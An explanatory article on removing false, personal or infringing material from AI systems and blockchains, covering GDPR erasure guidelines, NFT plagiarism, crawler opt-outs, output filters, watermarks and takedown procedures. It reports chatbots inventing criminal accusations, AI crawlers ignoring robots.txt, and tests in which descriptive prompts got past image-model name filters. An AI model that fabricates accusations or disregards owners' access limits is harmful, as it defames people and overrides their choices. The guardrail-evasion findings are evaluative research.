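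The right to correction, by contrast, applies wherever the information came from. An invented conviction is also hardly "publicly available" information, and California has recognised since 2025 that AI systems can contain personal information. A resident can therefore reasonably argue that a company must correct what its chatbot says about them. But individuals cannot sue to enforce this right and must rely on the state's privacy agency or attorney general.

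California also lets residents send a single deletion request to all registered data brokers, which are companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Brokers had to begin processing these requests in August 2026. The deletions remove some of the data that AI developers might otherwise buy, but they don't change existing models.

In individual cases, the US Federal Trade Commission can make a company delete an entire AI model. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face recognition models developed with users' pictures. Deleting the whole model avoids the uncertainties of unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. But the order came from a regulator's action against unlawful conduct, and a person who wants one false sentence removed has no right to demand that a model be deleted.

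## What happens when personal, infringing or defamatory material is put on a blockchain

Everalbum could obey the order to delete its face recognition models because it held them itself. No single party holds a public blockchain, because thousands of strangers each keep a copy. People who find their phone number, their drawing or a false accusation against them in a blockchain record have to work out which parts are on the chain and which are on ordinary servers, where an operator can still delete them.

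### Three ways onto the chain

In April 2018, Chinese websites were deleting an open letter by Yue Xin, a student at Peking University, in which she described the pressure the university put on her after she asked about an old rape allegation against a professor. Someone preserved the letter on Ethereum, using steps that would also preserve a list of home addresses. The sender converted the text into bytes, put them in the data field of a transaction, signed the transaction and paid a fee of about 50 cents. A node added the transaction to a block, and the other nodes copied it. Anyone can still read the letter through a block explorer, a website that displays a blockchain's entries and turns the bytes back into text.

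An NFT usually puts little more than a link on the blockchain. Many sellers store the linked image on IPFS, a storage network that computes a file's address from its hash. Any computer on the network can keep the file and deliver it to whoever requests that address. If one host deletes the image, the link still works until no other host has a copy.

An organisation can also keep a record in its own database and put only a hash on the chain. A university might do this with diplomas, so that an employer can hash the copy an applicant sends and compare the two hashes.

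| Material | What people can remove | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Text or data in a transaction | An explorer can hide it; a node operator can discard its own copy of old blocks | The entry on other nodes |
| NFT linked to an image | The host can delete the file; some programs let their owner change the link; the holder can send the token to an address nobody can use | The token's history, and any other copies of the image |
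| Hash of a record kept elsewhere | The organisation can delete the record and any secret used in making the hash | The hash, its date and the address that submitted it |

People have stored many kinds of files on Bitcoin's blockchain. In *A Quantitative Analysis of the Impact of Arbitrary Blockchain Content on Bitcoin* (2018), Roman Matzutt and colleagues found non-financial data in 1.4% of about 251 million transactions. They recovered more than 1,600 files, nearly all of them texts or images, including wedding pictures, the text of a book, and code for breaking the copy protection on DVDs. In at least two cases, someone had published another person's private details, such as telephone numbers, bank accounts and passwords. Two files listed links to child sexual abuse material.

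Gregoriadis, Muth and Florian extended this kind of search to Ethereum in 2022. The amount of non-payment data on Bitcoin grew greatly after January 2023, when a method called Ordinals made it easy to store whole files in transactions. By early 2024 users had made more than 60 million such entries, mostly short texts for trading tokens. In October 2025 the most widely used Bitcoin software raised its default limit for one type of data field from about 80 bytes to 100,000, and some node operators objected that they would be storing illegal files. The 60 million figure counts entries of every kind, so it does not measure the growth in harmful material.

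### The European guidelines on erasure

The linked hashes that protect a blockchain from fraud also obstruct lawful requests to erase personal data under the GDPR. The EDPB's final guidelines on this problem, adopted on 7 July 2026, allow organisations to use blockchains but strongly discourage storing personal data on them as plain text. An organisation may do so if its purpose requires a public record for as long as the chain exists and a formal assessment finds that the organisation has dealt with the risks. A public register of company directors might qualify, but a shop's customer list would not.

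Organisations also have to ask whether they need a blockchain. If they need one, the EDPB wants them to prefer a permissioned blockchain and to document their reasons for choosing any other kind. In the diploma example, the university is clearly the controller because it chose the blockchain and decided what to write on it. It remains responsible whatever the legal status of the nodes.

The guidelines warn that if a controller has not planned for deletion, compliance "may require deleting the whole blockchain". The crypto press noticed the phrase in the April 2025 draft, and Richardson (2025) used it in a headline, *‘Deleting the Whole Blockchain’*. It is a warning to controllers about bad design, and could not be carried out on Bitcoin. The industry also had more careful objections. ADAN, an industry association, argued that the draft classed too many technical participants as controllers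 and imposed a right to erasure that is incompatible with immutable records. Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani wrote that the guidelines were disconnected from how blockchains operate in practice.

The consultation drew more responses than any earlier EDPB consultation, according to El Derecho's *El Comité Europeo de Protección de Datos aprueba las Directrices* (2026), but the guidelines changed little. In its report on the responses, the EDPB (2026) said that most of the criticism rested on misunderstandings of the GDPR or concerned matters outside its remit. It refused to exempt public blockchains or to declare that wallet addresses, which identify users' accounts, are never personal data. The additions are mainly definitions and footnotes. One footnote lists wallet addresses and event logs among the data that can identify a person, and another cites EU financial rules that require some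 identity and transaction records to be kept for at least five years. The passages on when node operators become controllers are unchanged from the EDPB's (2025) consultation draft.

The EDPB is right that an organisation should not escape the GDPR by picking a database it cannot edit. Its advice that node operators form a legal entity to act as controller is weaker. A dozen banks that run a permissioned chain can do this, but it is hard to see how thousands of anonymous Bitcoin node operators in different countries could, or why they would.

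Deletion is more realistic where the operators know each other. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), which led the drafting of the guidelines, tested this in *Blockchain and the right to erasure* (2024). It set up an Ethereum network on which only approved validators could add blocks, ran transfers between several accounts, and then erased one account's data. The method relies on governance as much as on code. The operators identify the affected records, prepare a new version of the node software that can handle the inconsistency caused by the deletion, and install it on every node. The experiment also covered balances and the logs left by programs on the chain, which a search of the transactions alone would miss. The authority presents it as a demonstration, not a commercial product. The method cannot delete copies made before the update.

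Participants in public blockchains have occasionally agreed to drastic changes. In 2016, most Ethereum participants adopted new software to return money stolen from an investment fund called The DAO. A minority refused and continued under the old rules as Ethereum Classic. Even on the main chain, the change only moved the money, and the transactions that carried out the theft are still readable.

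### Hiding a telephone number

If nobody can delete an entry, the controller can still try to make it meaningless. Suppose a delivery company puts the hash of a customer's ten-digit telephone number on a public chain. There are 10¹⁰ possible numbers, and a computer that makes a billion guesses a second can hash them all in

10¹⁰ ÷ 10⁹ = 10 seconds

One of the results will match the entry. Real telephone numbers follow national formats, so in practice the search would be even shorter.

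The company can prevent this by mixing a long random secret, often called a salt, into the number before hashing it. A 128-bit secret has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so trying every combination of secret and number at the same speed would take around 10³² years. Anyone who has the secret can still do the search in ten seconds, so the company must keep it private and off the chain. When the customer asks for erasure, the company deletes both the number and the secret, and the hash left on the chain can no longer be traced to the number.

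This works only if every record has its own secret. If the company used one secret for all its customers, deleting it for one customer would make everyone else's entries impossible to verify, and two entries about the same customer would have identical hashes. The company must also delete the secret from its backups.

Encrypting the number before putting it on the chain is a weaker choice. The company could destroy the key later, but strangers would keep the encrypted text indefinitely and might be able to read it if someone broke the encryption method decades from now. The EDPB tells controllers to consider future quantum computers when they assess this risk.

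A cryptographic commitment can protect the number even against unlimited computing power. One common type, the Pedersen commitment, combines the number m with a random secret r:

C = gᵐ · hʳ

Here g and h are fixed public values, and the program keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. The company puts C on the chain. If it later reveals m and r, anybody can repeat the calculation and confirm that the number has not changed. Once the company has destroyed both, a search cannot identify the number, because each of the ten billion telephone numbers has exactly one secret that would produce the same C. A salted hash lacks this property, since normally only the true number and secret will match. A quantum computer could let the company find a second pair that fits C, so the commitment would no longer prove that the number was unchanged, but the computer would not reveal the customer's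 number.

The guidelines are not entirely consistent about hashes. One passage recommends a hash made with a secret key to prove that a record exists, while another advises against putting hashed personal data on a chain because it is then so hard to erase. A commitment whose secret the controller can destroy is the safer choice under either passage.

None of these methods hides the wallet address that signed the transaction. If an exchange has linked that address to the customer's passport, the entry may still identify her after the company has destroyed every secret. Whether the remaining data count as anonymous may also depend on the EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation. Gornitzky's *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026) reports that the EDPB opened a consultation on a draft in July 2026.

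### World and its iris codes

World, known until 2024 as Worldcoin, is an identity project co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It tries to give every person a single digital identity, so that websites can distinguish people from bots. A device called an Orb photographs a person's eyes and computes an iris code, a long string of bits that describes the texture of the iris. The system compares this code with those of everyone already registered. If none matches, the person's phone creates a secret, and a commitment to that secret goes onto a blockchain. The person can later use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they are one of the registered people without revealing which one.

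World never put the iris codes on the public chain. It kept them in a database, much as the EDPB recommends, but regulators still objected. Hashing the codes could not have solved the problem, because two scans of the same eye always differ a little and even a tiny difference produces a completely different hash. World needs codes that it can compare bit by bit, since two codes from the same eye disagree on far fewer bits than codes from different eyes, which disagree on about half.

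Erasure conflicts with World's purpose as well as its technology. If World deletes somebody's iris code, that person can return to an Orb and get a second identity. World therefore has a reason to keep each code for as long as the project lasts, including the codes of people who have left.

The Spanish authority ordered Worldcoin to stop processing biometric data, and a court supported the order in March 2024, according to IAPP's *Spain's National Court backs AEPD's Worldcoin decision* (2024). The company later committed to stop its activity in Spain, according to AEPD's *Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain*. The main European investigation took place in Bavaria, where the project had its European subsidiary. The Bavarian data protection authority (BayLDA) announced an initial order on 19 December 2024 in its press release *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024).

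The decision, published by the BayLDA (2025), requires the Worldcoin Foundation to erase iris codes collected between 24 July 2023 and 13 December 2024 if it still uses them for "passive comparison". The authority defines this as storing the codes and checking new registrations against them. The foundation has one week to comply after the decision becomes definitive, and must confirm the erasure in writing. It must also set up a proper deletion procedure and get explicit consent for certain steps, according to ID Tech. BeInCrypto reported that World appealed, arguing that the order concerned outdated practices. The appeal postpones the deadlines, which start only when the decision is definitive. Kenya's High Court was stricter in May 2025, when it gave the project seven days to delete the biometric data it had collected there.

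World had already changed its system in May 2024. It now splits each iris code into random-looking shares, held by separate parties, and said that it had deleted the old codes. For example, to split the digit 7, a program could pick a random digit, say 9, for one party and give the other party 8, because 9 + 8 = 17, which ends in 7. Neither party learns anything about the original digit from its own share, because that share would be equally likely whatever the digit was. The parties can use a technique called secure multi-party computation to calculate together whether two codes match without reassembling either one.

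This is a real improvement, because a thief who breaks into one party's computers gets nothing useful. World wants the courts to decide whether it also makes the data anonymous. A single party could argue that the data it holds is anonymous by citing the EU Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on coded names, which depended on what the recipient could reasonably find out. That argument is less convincing for the system as a whole, because the parties could rebuild the codes by working together. Even if they didn't, the system's purpose is to recognise a returning person by their eyes, so it can hardly have stopped processing data about identifiable people.

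### Copied pictures sold as NFTs

Creating (minting) an NFT of a picture does not transfer the picture's copyright. American law requires a signed written document for that, and a token containing a link is not normally one. The seller can add a licence, as the Bored Ape Yacht Club does by letting buyers use their cartoon apes commercially. But sellers can only license rights they hold. If the picture copies somebody else's work, the buyer gets no permission from the owner of that work. If an AI model generated the picture with no human author, there is no American copyright in it to license.

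Image generators make it cheap to produce a collection from somebody else's art. A seller can upload an illustrator's drawing of a fox, generate 500 versions with different hats and backgrounds, and list them on a marketplace under an invented artist's name. Many marketplaces create the token only when somebody buys it, so the seller risks almost no money. Plagiarism was common even before good generators were widely available. In January 2022 OpenSea, then the largest NFT marketplace, said that over 80% of the items people had made with its free minting tool were plagiarised works, fake collections or spam.

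The illustrator has the same claims as she would over any other AI-generated picture. The infringing acts are usually copying her drawing, uploading the result and displaying it. A token that holds only a link contains none of her drawing, so a court may not regard the token itself as a copy.

If she complains to the marketplace, it can remove the listing and stop showing the picture. The token stays in the buyer's wallet, and other marketplaces that read the same chain may still list it, so she has to complain to each of them and to whoever hosts the image file. Complaining to the host is often the most useful step, because deleting the file removes the picture from every marketplace that relies on it. Deleting the file doesn't work if the marketplaces have saved their own copies or if the seller stored the picture on the chain.

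In April 2022, the Hangzhou Internet Court held the NFT platform BigVerse liable for helping a user infringe copyright. The user had minted a cartoon of a fat tiger getting vaccinated and sold it for 899 yuan, although the picture still carried the social media watermark of the artist, Ma Qianli. A company held the exclusive rights to the work. The judges said BigVerse should have checked for some initial proof of ownership, since it took a fee when users minted and a commission when they sold. BigVerse had to pay 4,000 yuan, about $600, and an appeal court upheld the ruling that December.

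Nobody could delete the token, so the court accepted sending it to an address for which no one has the key. Nobody can sell it again, but the entry remains visible. This is probably as close to removal as a court can get. In the United States after *Cox*, a platform would not be contributorily liable for failing to check ownership, though its commission could support a vicarious claim.

### Accusations nobody can delete

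If a former business partner writes in an Ethereum transaction that a named baker poisons her customers, he is liable as the author, like anyone who posts a defamatory statement online. The baker still has to prove publication, which may be hard because thousands of nodes have copied the data but a person may not have decoded it. Visitor records from a block explorer, or a customer who read the entry, would be better evidence than the number of copies.

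Node operators are unlikely defendants because they store every valid transaction automatically, without reading it. In the United States, Section 230 should protect both them and the block explorer, since somebody else supplied the statement. In England, a person who only operates the equipment has a defence if they took reasonable care and had no reason to believe that they were contributing to a defamatory publication. A complaint could weaken that defence. An operator who receives one can discard old blocks from their own computer but cannot remove the accusation from anybody else's.

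In England and many American states, the baker has one year to sue, normally counted from the first publication. The accusation may stay readable for decades after that, and she may discover it only when a chatbot with web search finds it on a block explorer and repeats it. The chatbot's answer would be a new statement by a different company, so she might still have a claim against that company.

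An injunction binds people and does not itself change the ledger. A court can order the author not to repeat the accusation, and perhaps to add a transaction that withdraws it. Outside the United States, it may also be able to order the block explorer to hide the text and a search engine to stop listing the page. These orders would remove the accusation from the places where nearly everybody would see it, though a determined reader running a node could still find it.

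The baker first has to find out who wrote it. A wallet address doesn't include a name, but the author needed cryptocurrency to pay the fee and may have bought it from an exchange that checked his passport. A court can order the exchange to identify him. In 2022, courts in London and New York let claimants in cryptocurrency theft cases serve legal documents on unknown defendants by sending tokens to their wallets.

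In Europe she could also use the GDPR against the explorer and the search engine, because they control what their websites show. That may be quicker than a defamation claim. A blockchain's permanence can also protect a true accusation from people who want to suppress it, as with Yue Xin's letter.

### What a licence registry proves

Some companies want to use blockchains to manage permission to train AI on creative works. On Story, a blockchain that opened to the public in February 2025, creators can register a work as a token and attach licence terms. Programs on the blockchain can then divide payments among the creators of the original work and its successive adaptations. An AI developer could in theory look up a picture, accept the terms and pay the illustrator automatically.

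An entry in such a registry proves that someone with a particular key submitted a particular hash by a certain date. This can be useful evidence, and the date matters most when two people both say they drew a picture first. In 2018 the Hangzhou Internet Court accepted a blockchain record as proof that a website had published an infringing article, after examining how a program had captured the page and computed the hash.

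The blockchain entry does not prove that the person who registered the work created it. If a thief registers the illustrator's picture of a fox before she does, the thief will have the earlier date, but a developer who pays the thief still has no permission from her. The entry also does not prove that the illustrator is free to license the picture, since she may have sold the rights to a publisher. Official registers can be wrong too, but registration with the US Copyright Office has legal effects that a private blockchain cannot create, including the right of American owners to sue.

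Matching copies to registry entries is also difficult. Cropping a picture or saving it in another format changes its hash, so a developer who checks hashes will miss most copies found on the web. Registries can use fingerprints that tolerate small changes, but these produce some false matches. A label attached to the file, such as content credentials, can get lost when somebody copies the picture.

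Automatic payment also works only inside the system. If a developer scrapes the fox from a website and trains on it elsewhere, no program on the chain will detect the use or collect a fee. A registry can help developers who want licences, but the illustrator still needs a lawyer to act against those who don't.

### Models that no company runs

Other projects use blockchains to run AI models without a central operator. Bittensor, one of the best known, pays participants in its own cryptocurrency. In a typical part of the network, miners run models on their own machines, validators send them tasks and score the answers, and the blockchain converts the scores into payments. The weights are ordinary files on the miners' computers, and the answers usually stay off the chain too, so the blockchain does not make the model immutable. The model is still hard to change or remove, because many people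 have copies and some of them are anonymous.

Suppose an app built on such a network tells a user that the baker poisoned somebody. Several people contributed to that answer:

- The company behind the app chose the network and showed the answer to the user. It can filter what it shows, and it normally has a name and an address.
- The miner ran the model that generated the accusation. Unlike a Bitcoin node, it did not merely pass on somebody else's words, so Section 230 is a doubtful defence.
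- The developer of the model released the weights, perhaps years ago, and may have no control over how anybody uses them.
- The holders of the network's tokens may vote on its rules.

The app company is the obvious defendant, for the same reason that the Munich court held Google responsible for its overviews. The company selected the system and is the only participant that can easily stop the answer from reaching users. It would probably also be a controller under the GDPR. Miners who choose their own model and decide what to log might be controllers too, by the reasoning the EDPB applies to nodes that choose transactions, although the EDPB's guidelines do not cover AI networks.

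Token holders cannot assume that they are safe from liability. In March 2023 a federal judge in California let victims of a cryptocurrency theft argue that the holders of voting tokens in a project called bZx were partners, and therefore personally liable for its negligence. That ruling concerned lost money and only allowed the claim to continue. A court may well be reluctant to extend it to a defamatory statement and a person who holds a few tokens, has never voted and had little to do with the statement.

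Correction is a harder problem than liability. OpenAI can block a name for every ChatGPT user by adding it to one blocklist. On an open network, the baker would have to persuade every miner to make the change, and a new miner could still join with the old weights. If those weights have memorised a novel, each miner also has a copy of it, on the Munich court's view in the GEMA case. A filter in the app protects the baker only from the app's own users, not from anyone who connects to the network directly or downloads the weights and runs the model at home.

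## What platforms do to prevent and repair harm

A company that controls its own model can start preventing harm when it chooses the training data. Most safeguards reduce one risk but not others. For example, a licence for a newspaper's archive settles a copyright claim but doesn't stop a chatbot from inventing a criminal conviction.

### Licences

The safest way to train on a protected work is to pay for it. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that the magazine publisher has signed a multi-year agreement. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had relied on fair use for years but by early November 2026 had made its first paid deal with a news publisher, the Associated Press. Lawsuits continue, and *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, a tracker kept by Tobitt (2026), added a suit by US newspapers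 against the browser company Brave the same month.

The Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025), a list the rights holders' group updated in October 2026, presents such agreements as evidence of "robust and expanding licensing markets". The Third Circuit's remarks about licensing markets in *ROSS* give the group a legal reason to count them.

Training rights are fading from newer AI licensing deals, according to Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 deals (The Media Copilot, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, 2026). Publishers can instead sell access to their articles for retrieval. Yahoo recently became the first licensee of the Internet Licensing Collective, which pays publishers for content used in AI search. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that the payments depend on how much of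 the content an AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher. Such a licence covers the kind of chatbot answer at issue in the Like Company case but doesn't settle the dispute over training. It also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model can misstate a licensed article as easily as any other.

### Opt-outs and crawlers

Owners who don't want to sell can ask crawlers to stay away, usually through robots.txt. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested how well this works by changing the file on a busy university website every two weeks and recording what self-declared bots requested. When the file closed the whole site, OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, which collect training data, requested only the file itself. ByteDance's Bytespider, whose operator doesn't promise to obey, sent 97% of its requests to forbidden pages.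 When the file left one section open, only about 31% of GPTBot's requests were for permitted pages. The experiment covered a single site and can't show much about crawlers that pose as ordinary browsers.

Chatbots also fetch web pages when a user asks about them. OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, obeyed the full ban in the university test in early 2025. That December, OpenAI dropped its commitment to follow robots.txt for such requests, reasoning that a person had started them. In the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had listed it, according to PPC Land (2026). Anthropic says its fetcher obeys robots.txt.

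The 2026 figure comes from TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging bots and so has a commercial interest in the problem. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, and Digiday cites a TollBit figure of 30% for the fourth quarter.

Cloudflare, whose network serves more than 20% of web domains, can block a bot outright. Since 15 September 2026, it has blocked training crawlers and user-triggered fetchers by default on pages with advertisements, but only for domains new to its service. It has also created a line for robots.txt where owners can state separate preferences for search, AI answers and training, as *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes. But news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to research from Rutgers and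 Wharton cited by PPC Land.

In Europe, a developer cannot rely on the general text and data mining exception after a valid opt-out, whether or not its crawler reads robots.txt. American law gives robots.txt less weight. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein compared it to a "keep off the grass" sign and dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had circumvented a technical barrier by ignoring it. A Cloudflare block is much closer to a technical barrier, so a developer who gets around one takes a greater legal risk.

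### Removing duplicates and personal details

After collecting the data, a developer can remove the duplicates that encourage memorisation. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near-copies, a program typically cuts each document into short overlapping runs of words and calculates

J = (runs found in both documents) ÷ (runs found in either)

If two versions of a news story have 100 runs in total and share 90 of them, they score 0.9. If the developer has set the limit at 0.8, the program drops one of the versions.

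Removing repeated passages from training data reduced verbatim memorisation about tenfold in experiments summarised in *Merlin* (2026). Exact duplicates made up 6.7% of C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and 18.6% of a collection of news articles. In another experiment, described in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), privacy attacks were much less successful against models retrained on deduplicated text. Models seldom memorise passages that occur only a few times, according to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025).

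Image models respond similarly. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) found that when only some training pictures have duplicates, a model tends to memorise the duplicated ones and generalise from the rest.

Altered copies are harder to deal with. *Merlin* cites a finding that they add to memorisation at about 0.8 times the rate of exact copies, so ten slightly edited copies of a poem count for roughly eight identical ones. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) found that more capable models increasingly learn the same thing from texts that have the same meaning but different wording. A model trained on a single copy of a famous novel will probably still learn its plot from thousands of reviews and fan pages. Deduplication also does little to stop a model from learning characters, because it can learn what Mario looks like from a thousand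 different pictures, none of which are duplicates.

Developers can also mask names, addresses and telephone numbers before training, as OpenAI now does. A program that found 99% of the estimated 12.6 million email addresses in the Pile would still miss about 126,000. Masking makes a model less likely to output someone's real address, but it cannot prevent the model from generating a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime.

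### Filters for characters and passages

An image service can check the prompt, change it, or check the finished picture. The simplest prompt filter is a list of forbidden names. Some services have a language model rewrite the request, so that "Mario" becomes a description of a generic plumber. They can also use a negative prompt, a list of things the picture should not contain. The generator's usual comparison between estimates with and without the prompt then becomes a comparison between the wanted and the unwanted words:

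ε = ε(unwanted) + s · [ε(wanted) − ε(unwanted)]

When s is greater than 1, the result moves past the wanted estimate, further from the unwanted one. If the negative prompt contains "Mario" and "red cap", each step pushes the picture away from both.

He and colleagues tested these methods on 50 characters with an open image model. Without protection, prompts that named the characters produced about 30 of them. Rewriting the prompts reduced this to 14, and adding negative prompts reduced it to about 4. The pictures still matched the user's general request at least as well as before. In a similar test with prompts that did not name the character, the method in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization* (2024) reduced the share of characters that appeared from about 27% to between 0% and 2%. The combined method needs to know which character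 to avoid, so it works best for famous ones.

Commercial services do worse than these experiments suggest they could. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, March 2026) tested eleven commercial and three open-weight models with 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. The open-weight models refused none of the prompts, Stability AI's commercial models refused about 1%, and Amazon's Titan refused about 50%. Most models produced a recognisable character, celebrity or logo in 30% to 45% of attempts.

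On average, the models refused only 7% to 8% of prompts that described the subject without naming it, and 27% to 28% of such prompts produced a recognisable character, person or logo. The descriptions were fairly detailed, so vaguer requests would probably succeed less often. The true success rate may also be lower, because the program that judged the pictures was right only 67.7% of the time on a separate set of labelled images and tended to flag protected material where there was none. Even so, the gap between named and unnamed prompts suggests that many services rely heavily on recognising names.

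Text services can compare an answer with an index of protected passages before showing it. For example, GitHub's programming assistant Copilot can withhold a suggestion if the suggestion and its surrounding code, roughly 150 characters in all, match public code. These checks are good at catching long verbatim copies but miss close paraphrases.

Courts have given these filters some weight. In his *Bartz* ruling on training, Judge Alsup noted that Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to keep infringing text from reaching them. In a separate case over song lyrics, Anthropic settled part of music publishers' request for an injunction in January 2025 by agreeing to maintain its existing safeguards. Stability's prompt blocks also led Getty to drop its claim over outputs in their London case.

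### Blocked names and checked answers

In late 2024, ChatGPT could not print the names of several people, including Brian Hood. TechSpot also lists David Faber, the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, and the Italian data protection official Guido Scorza. David Mayer's name was also blocked for a time. When a user typed one of the names that 404 Media tested, ChatGPT showed an error message and ended the chat. An article reproduced by the AI Incident Database attributes this to a fixed filter outside the model.

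Some of the blocks followed false accusations. For example, ChatGPT had claimed that Turley was involved in a sexual harassment scandal that never happened, citing a newspaper article. It was unclear which David Mayer the filter was meant to protect, and OpenAI later said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

The blocks affected only ChatGPT itself, not the interface through which other companies use OpenAI's models (Willison, 2024). An app built on the same model could therefore still have repeated the story about Turley. Anyone who gets a company to block a false statement should ask which products the block covers.

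A more precise safeguard is to check each answer against the pages the service retrieved. A second model splits the answer into separate claims, looks for a passage that supports each one, and removes or flags claims without support. Google could have caught the worst errors in the Munich case this way, since no linked page connected the publishers with the dubious companies. The method fails if the page is wrong, or if the second model repeats the first model's mistake and treats two similar names as the same company. For serious allegations against private people, the service can also refuse to answer unless it finds a reliable source.

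### When filters block too much

Filters also stop lawful material, and even an accurate filter can stop a lot of it. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers about named people, and 1,000 of them contain a false accusation. If a filter catches 90% of the false accusations but wrongly flags 2% of the other answers, it correctly flags 900 answers and wrongly flags 19,980.

| | Flagged | Shown |
|---|---|---|
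| Answers with a false accusation | 900 | 100 |
| Other answers | 19,980 | 979,020 |

The program blocks about 22 harmless answers for every false accusation it stops. If the company checked only answers that mention crime or misconduct, the program would block far fewer harmless ones, but many of those would be accurate reports about corrupt officials.

Parody is difficult for filters because Mickey Mouse is easier to recognise than a joke about Disney. *InGuard* (2026), a filter for image generators, is meant to avoid some unnecessary blocking. Its designers chose five characters to block and also tested whether the filter left others alone. One of the five is Snow White. Disney owns its 1937 film version, but anyone may illustrate the Grimm fairy tale, so a filter that blocks prompts just for containing her name will refuse some lawful pictures. None of the test's prompt categories covers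 parody.

Name blocks are the crudest measure, because they also suppress accurate reports and affect other people with the same name. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* treats the blocks as a way for OpenAI to avoid nuisance legal threats. Name blocks also reward people who complain about accurate reports, because blocking a name is easier than finding out who is right.

Poland challenged the EU's copyright rules for platforms that host users' uploads, and in 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU held that a filter would be incompatible with freedom of expression if it could not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads. The ruling does not directly cover image generators, but it would be a natural starting point for a European court deciding how broad a filter it could order. American companies are generally free to refuse any request.

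Supporters of filters can argue that a satirist whose request is blocked can use another program or draw the picture, while Turley could do little about an accusation he had never seen. That is a good reason to accept some overblocking of serious allegations and near-identical copies, but not to block a whole name when the company could block one false claim.

### Warnings

Warnings are easy to add, but courts disagree about how well they protect platforms from liability. They helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's defamation suit in Georgia. The judge wrote, in a passage quoted on Eric Goldman's blog, that a user like Frederick Riehl would not have believed ChatGPT's accusation "without attempting to verify it". DW reports that judges in Munich rejected a similar defence from Google.

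The difference is partly that Riehl had a specific reason to distrust the summary, while the Munich overviews contained no warning. OpenAI's terms also tell users not to rely on its output as a "sole source of truth", as AEI notes, but very few users read the terms before asking a question. A company that wants its warnings to be effective should put them next to the doubtful claim.

Telling users to check the sources is also of limited use. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) cites Pew Research Center findings that people click on fewer links when an AI summary appears, and adds that an invented claim has no source to check.

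Techdirt also warns that chatbot operators might leave countries that follow the Munich ruling, since no company can make its answers completely accurate. The risk seems smaller than Techdirt suggests, because the court only banned particular statements after a complaint and did not award damages for every error.

### Watermarks and content credentials

Google's SynthID adds a hidden mark to AI-generated pictures, sound, video and text. In a picture, the mark is a pattern spread across the pixels that is too faint for people to see, but a detector can find it.

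Text has no pixels, so the mark has to be in the choice of words. In a simple scheme, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at every position, and the program slightly favours one half. Ordinary text would contain favoured tokens about half the time. If a passage of T tokens contains g favoured ones, the detector calculates

z = (g − T/2) ÷ √(T/4)

A higher z makes chance a less likely explanation. Suppose the program picks favoured tokens 60% of the time:

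| Length of the text | Expected favoured tokens | z | How often chance alone gives this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 15 | 1.0 | about 1 in 6 |
| 200 tokens | 120 | 2.8 | about 1 in 400 |
| 1,000 tokens | 600 | 6.3 | less than 1 in a billion |

SynthID chooses tokens in a more elaborate way, but it also needs enough text for its watermark to be detected. A single defamatory sentence is usually too short to trace, and thoroughly rewriting or translating a longer text weakens the watermark. Factual answers are harder to watermark than stories because the program has fewer words to choose from.

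Watermarks in images are more durable. Google designed SynthID to survive cropping, colour filters and compression, which are most of the changes made to images on social media. A deliberate attack can still remove these watermarks. In 2025, researchers at the University of Waterloo reported removing SynthID from most of their test images, although Google disputed their success rate.

Content credentials are a signed record attached to a file that can state which program made the picture and how people edited it. C2PA, a group of companies whose founders include Adobe and Microsoft, maintains the standard. The record contains a hash of the picture, so software can detect a change that the record does not mention. But many websites discard the record when they process an upload, and a screenshot of the picture does not include it. When The Washington Post uploaded a generated video with content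 credentials to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube gave users any sign that the video was artificial, in a notice in its description. Developers can combine content credentials with an invisible watermark that points to a stored copy of the record.

These tools would be useful to the teacher in the fake robbery picture. If a detector found SynthID in the picture, she could show her employer that Google's software had generated or edited it. The mark alone would not identify who wrote the prompt. If the detector found nothing, that would prove very little, because people can run open models without a watermark. Marks are almost irrelevant to copyright infringement, since a picture of Mario can infringe whether or not it is labeled.

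### Complaint forms and removal requests

American copyright law gives websites a strong reason to answer complaints. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a site that stores users' uploads can avoid damages if it promptly removes material after a valid notice from the copyright owner and meets certain other conditions. The user can object, and the site may then restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. A person who knowingly makes a false claim in a notice can be liable for the harm it causes.

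The procedure suits an infringing picture on a social network. It less clearly protects a company whose own model made the picture, because the law covers material stored "at the direction of a user". Removing one picture from a gallery also doesn't stop the model from generating a similar one.

No comparable American statute covers defamatory chatbot answers, so companies decide which complaints their forms accept. An AI answer may also have no fixed web address to report. The person complaining should save the exact question, the full answer, the date and any links, and explain why each statement is false.

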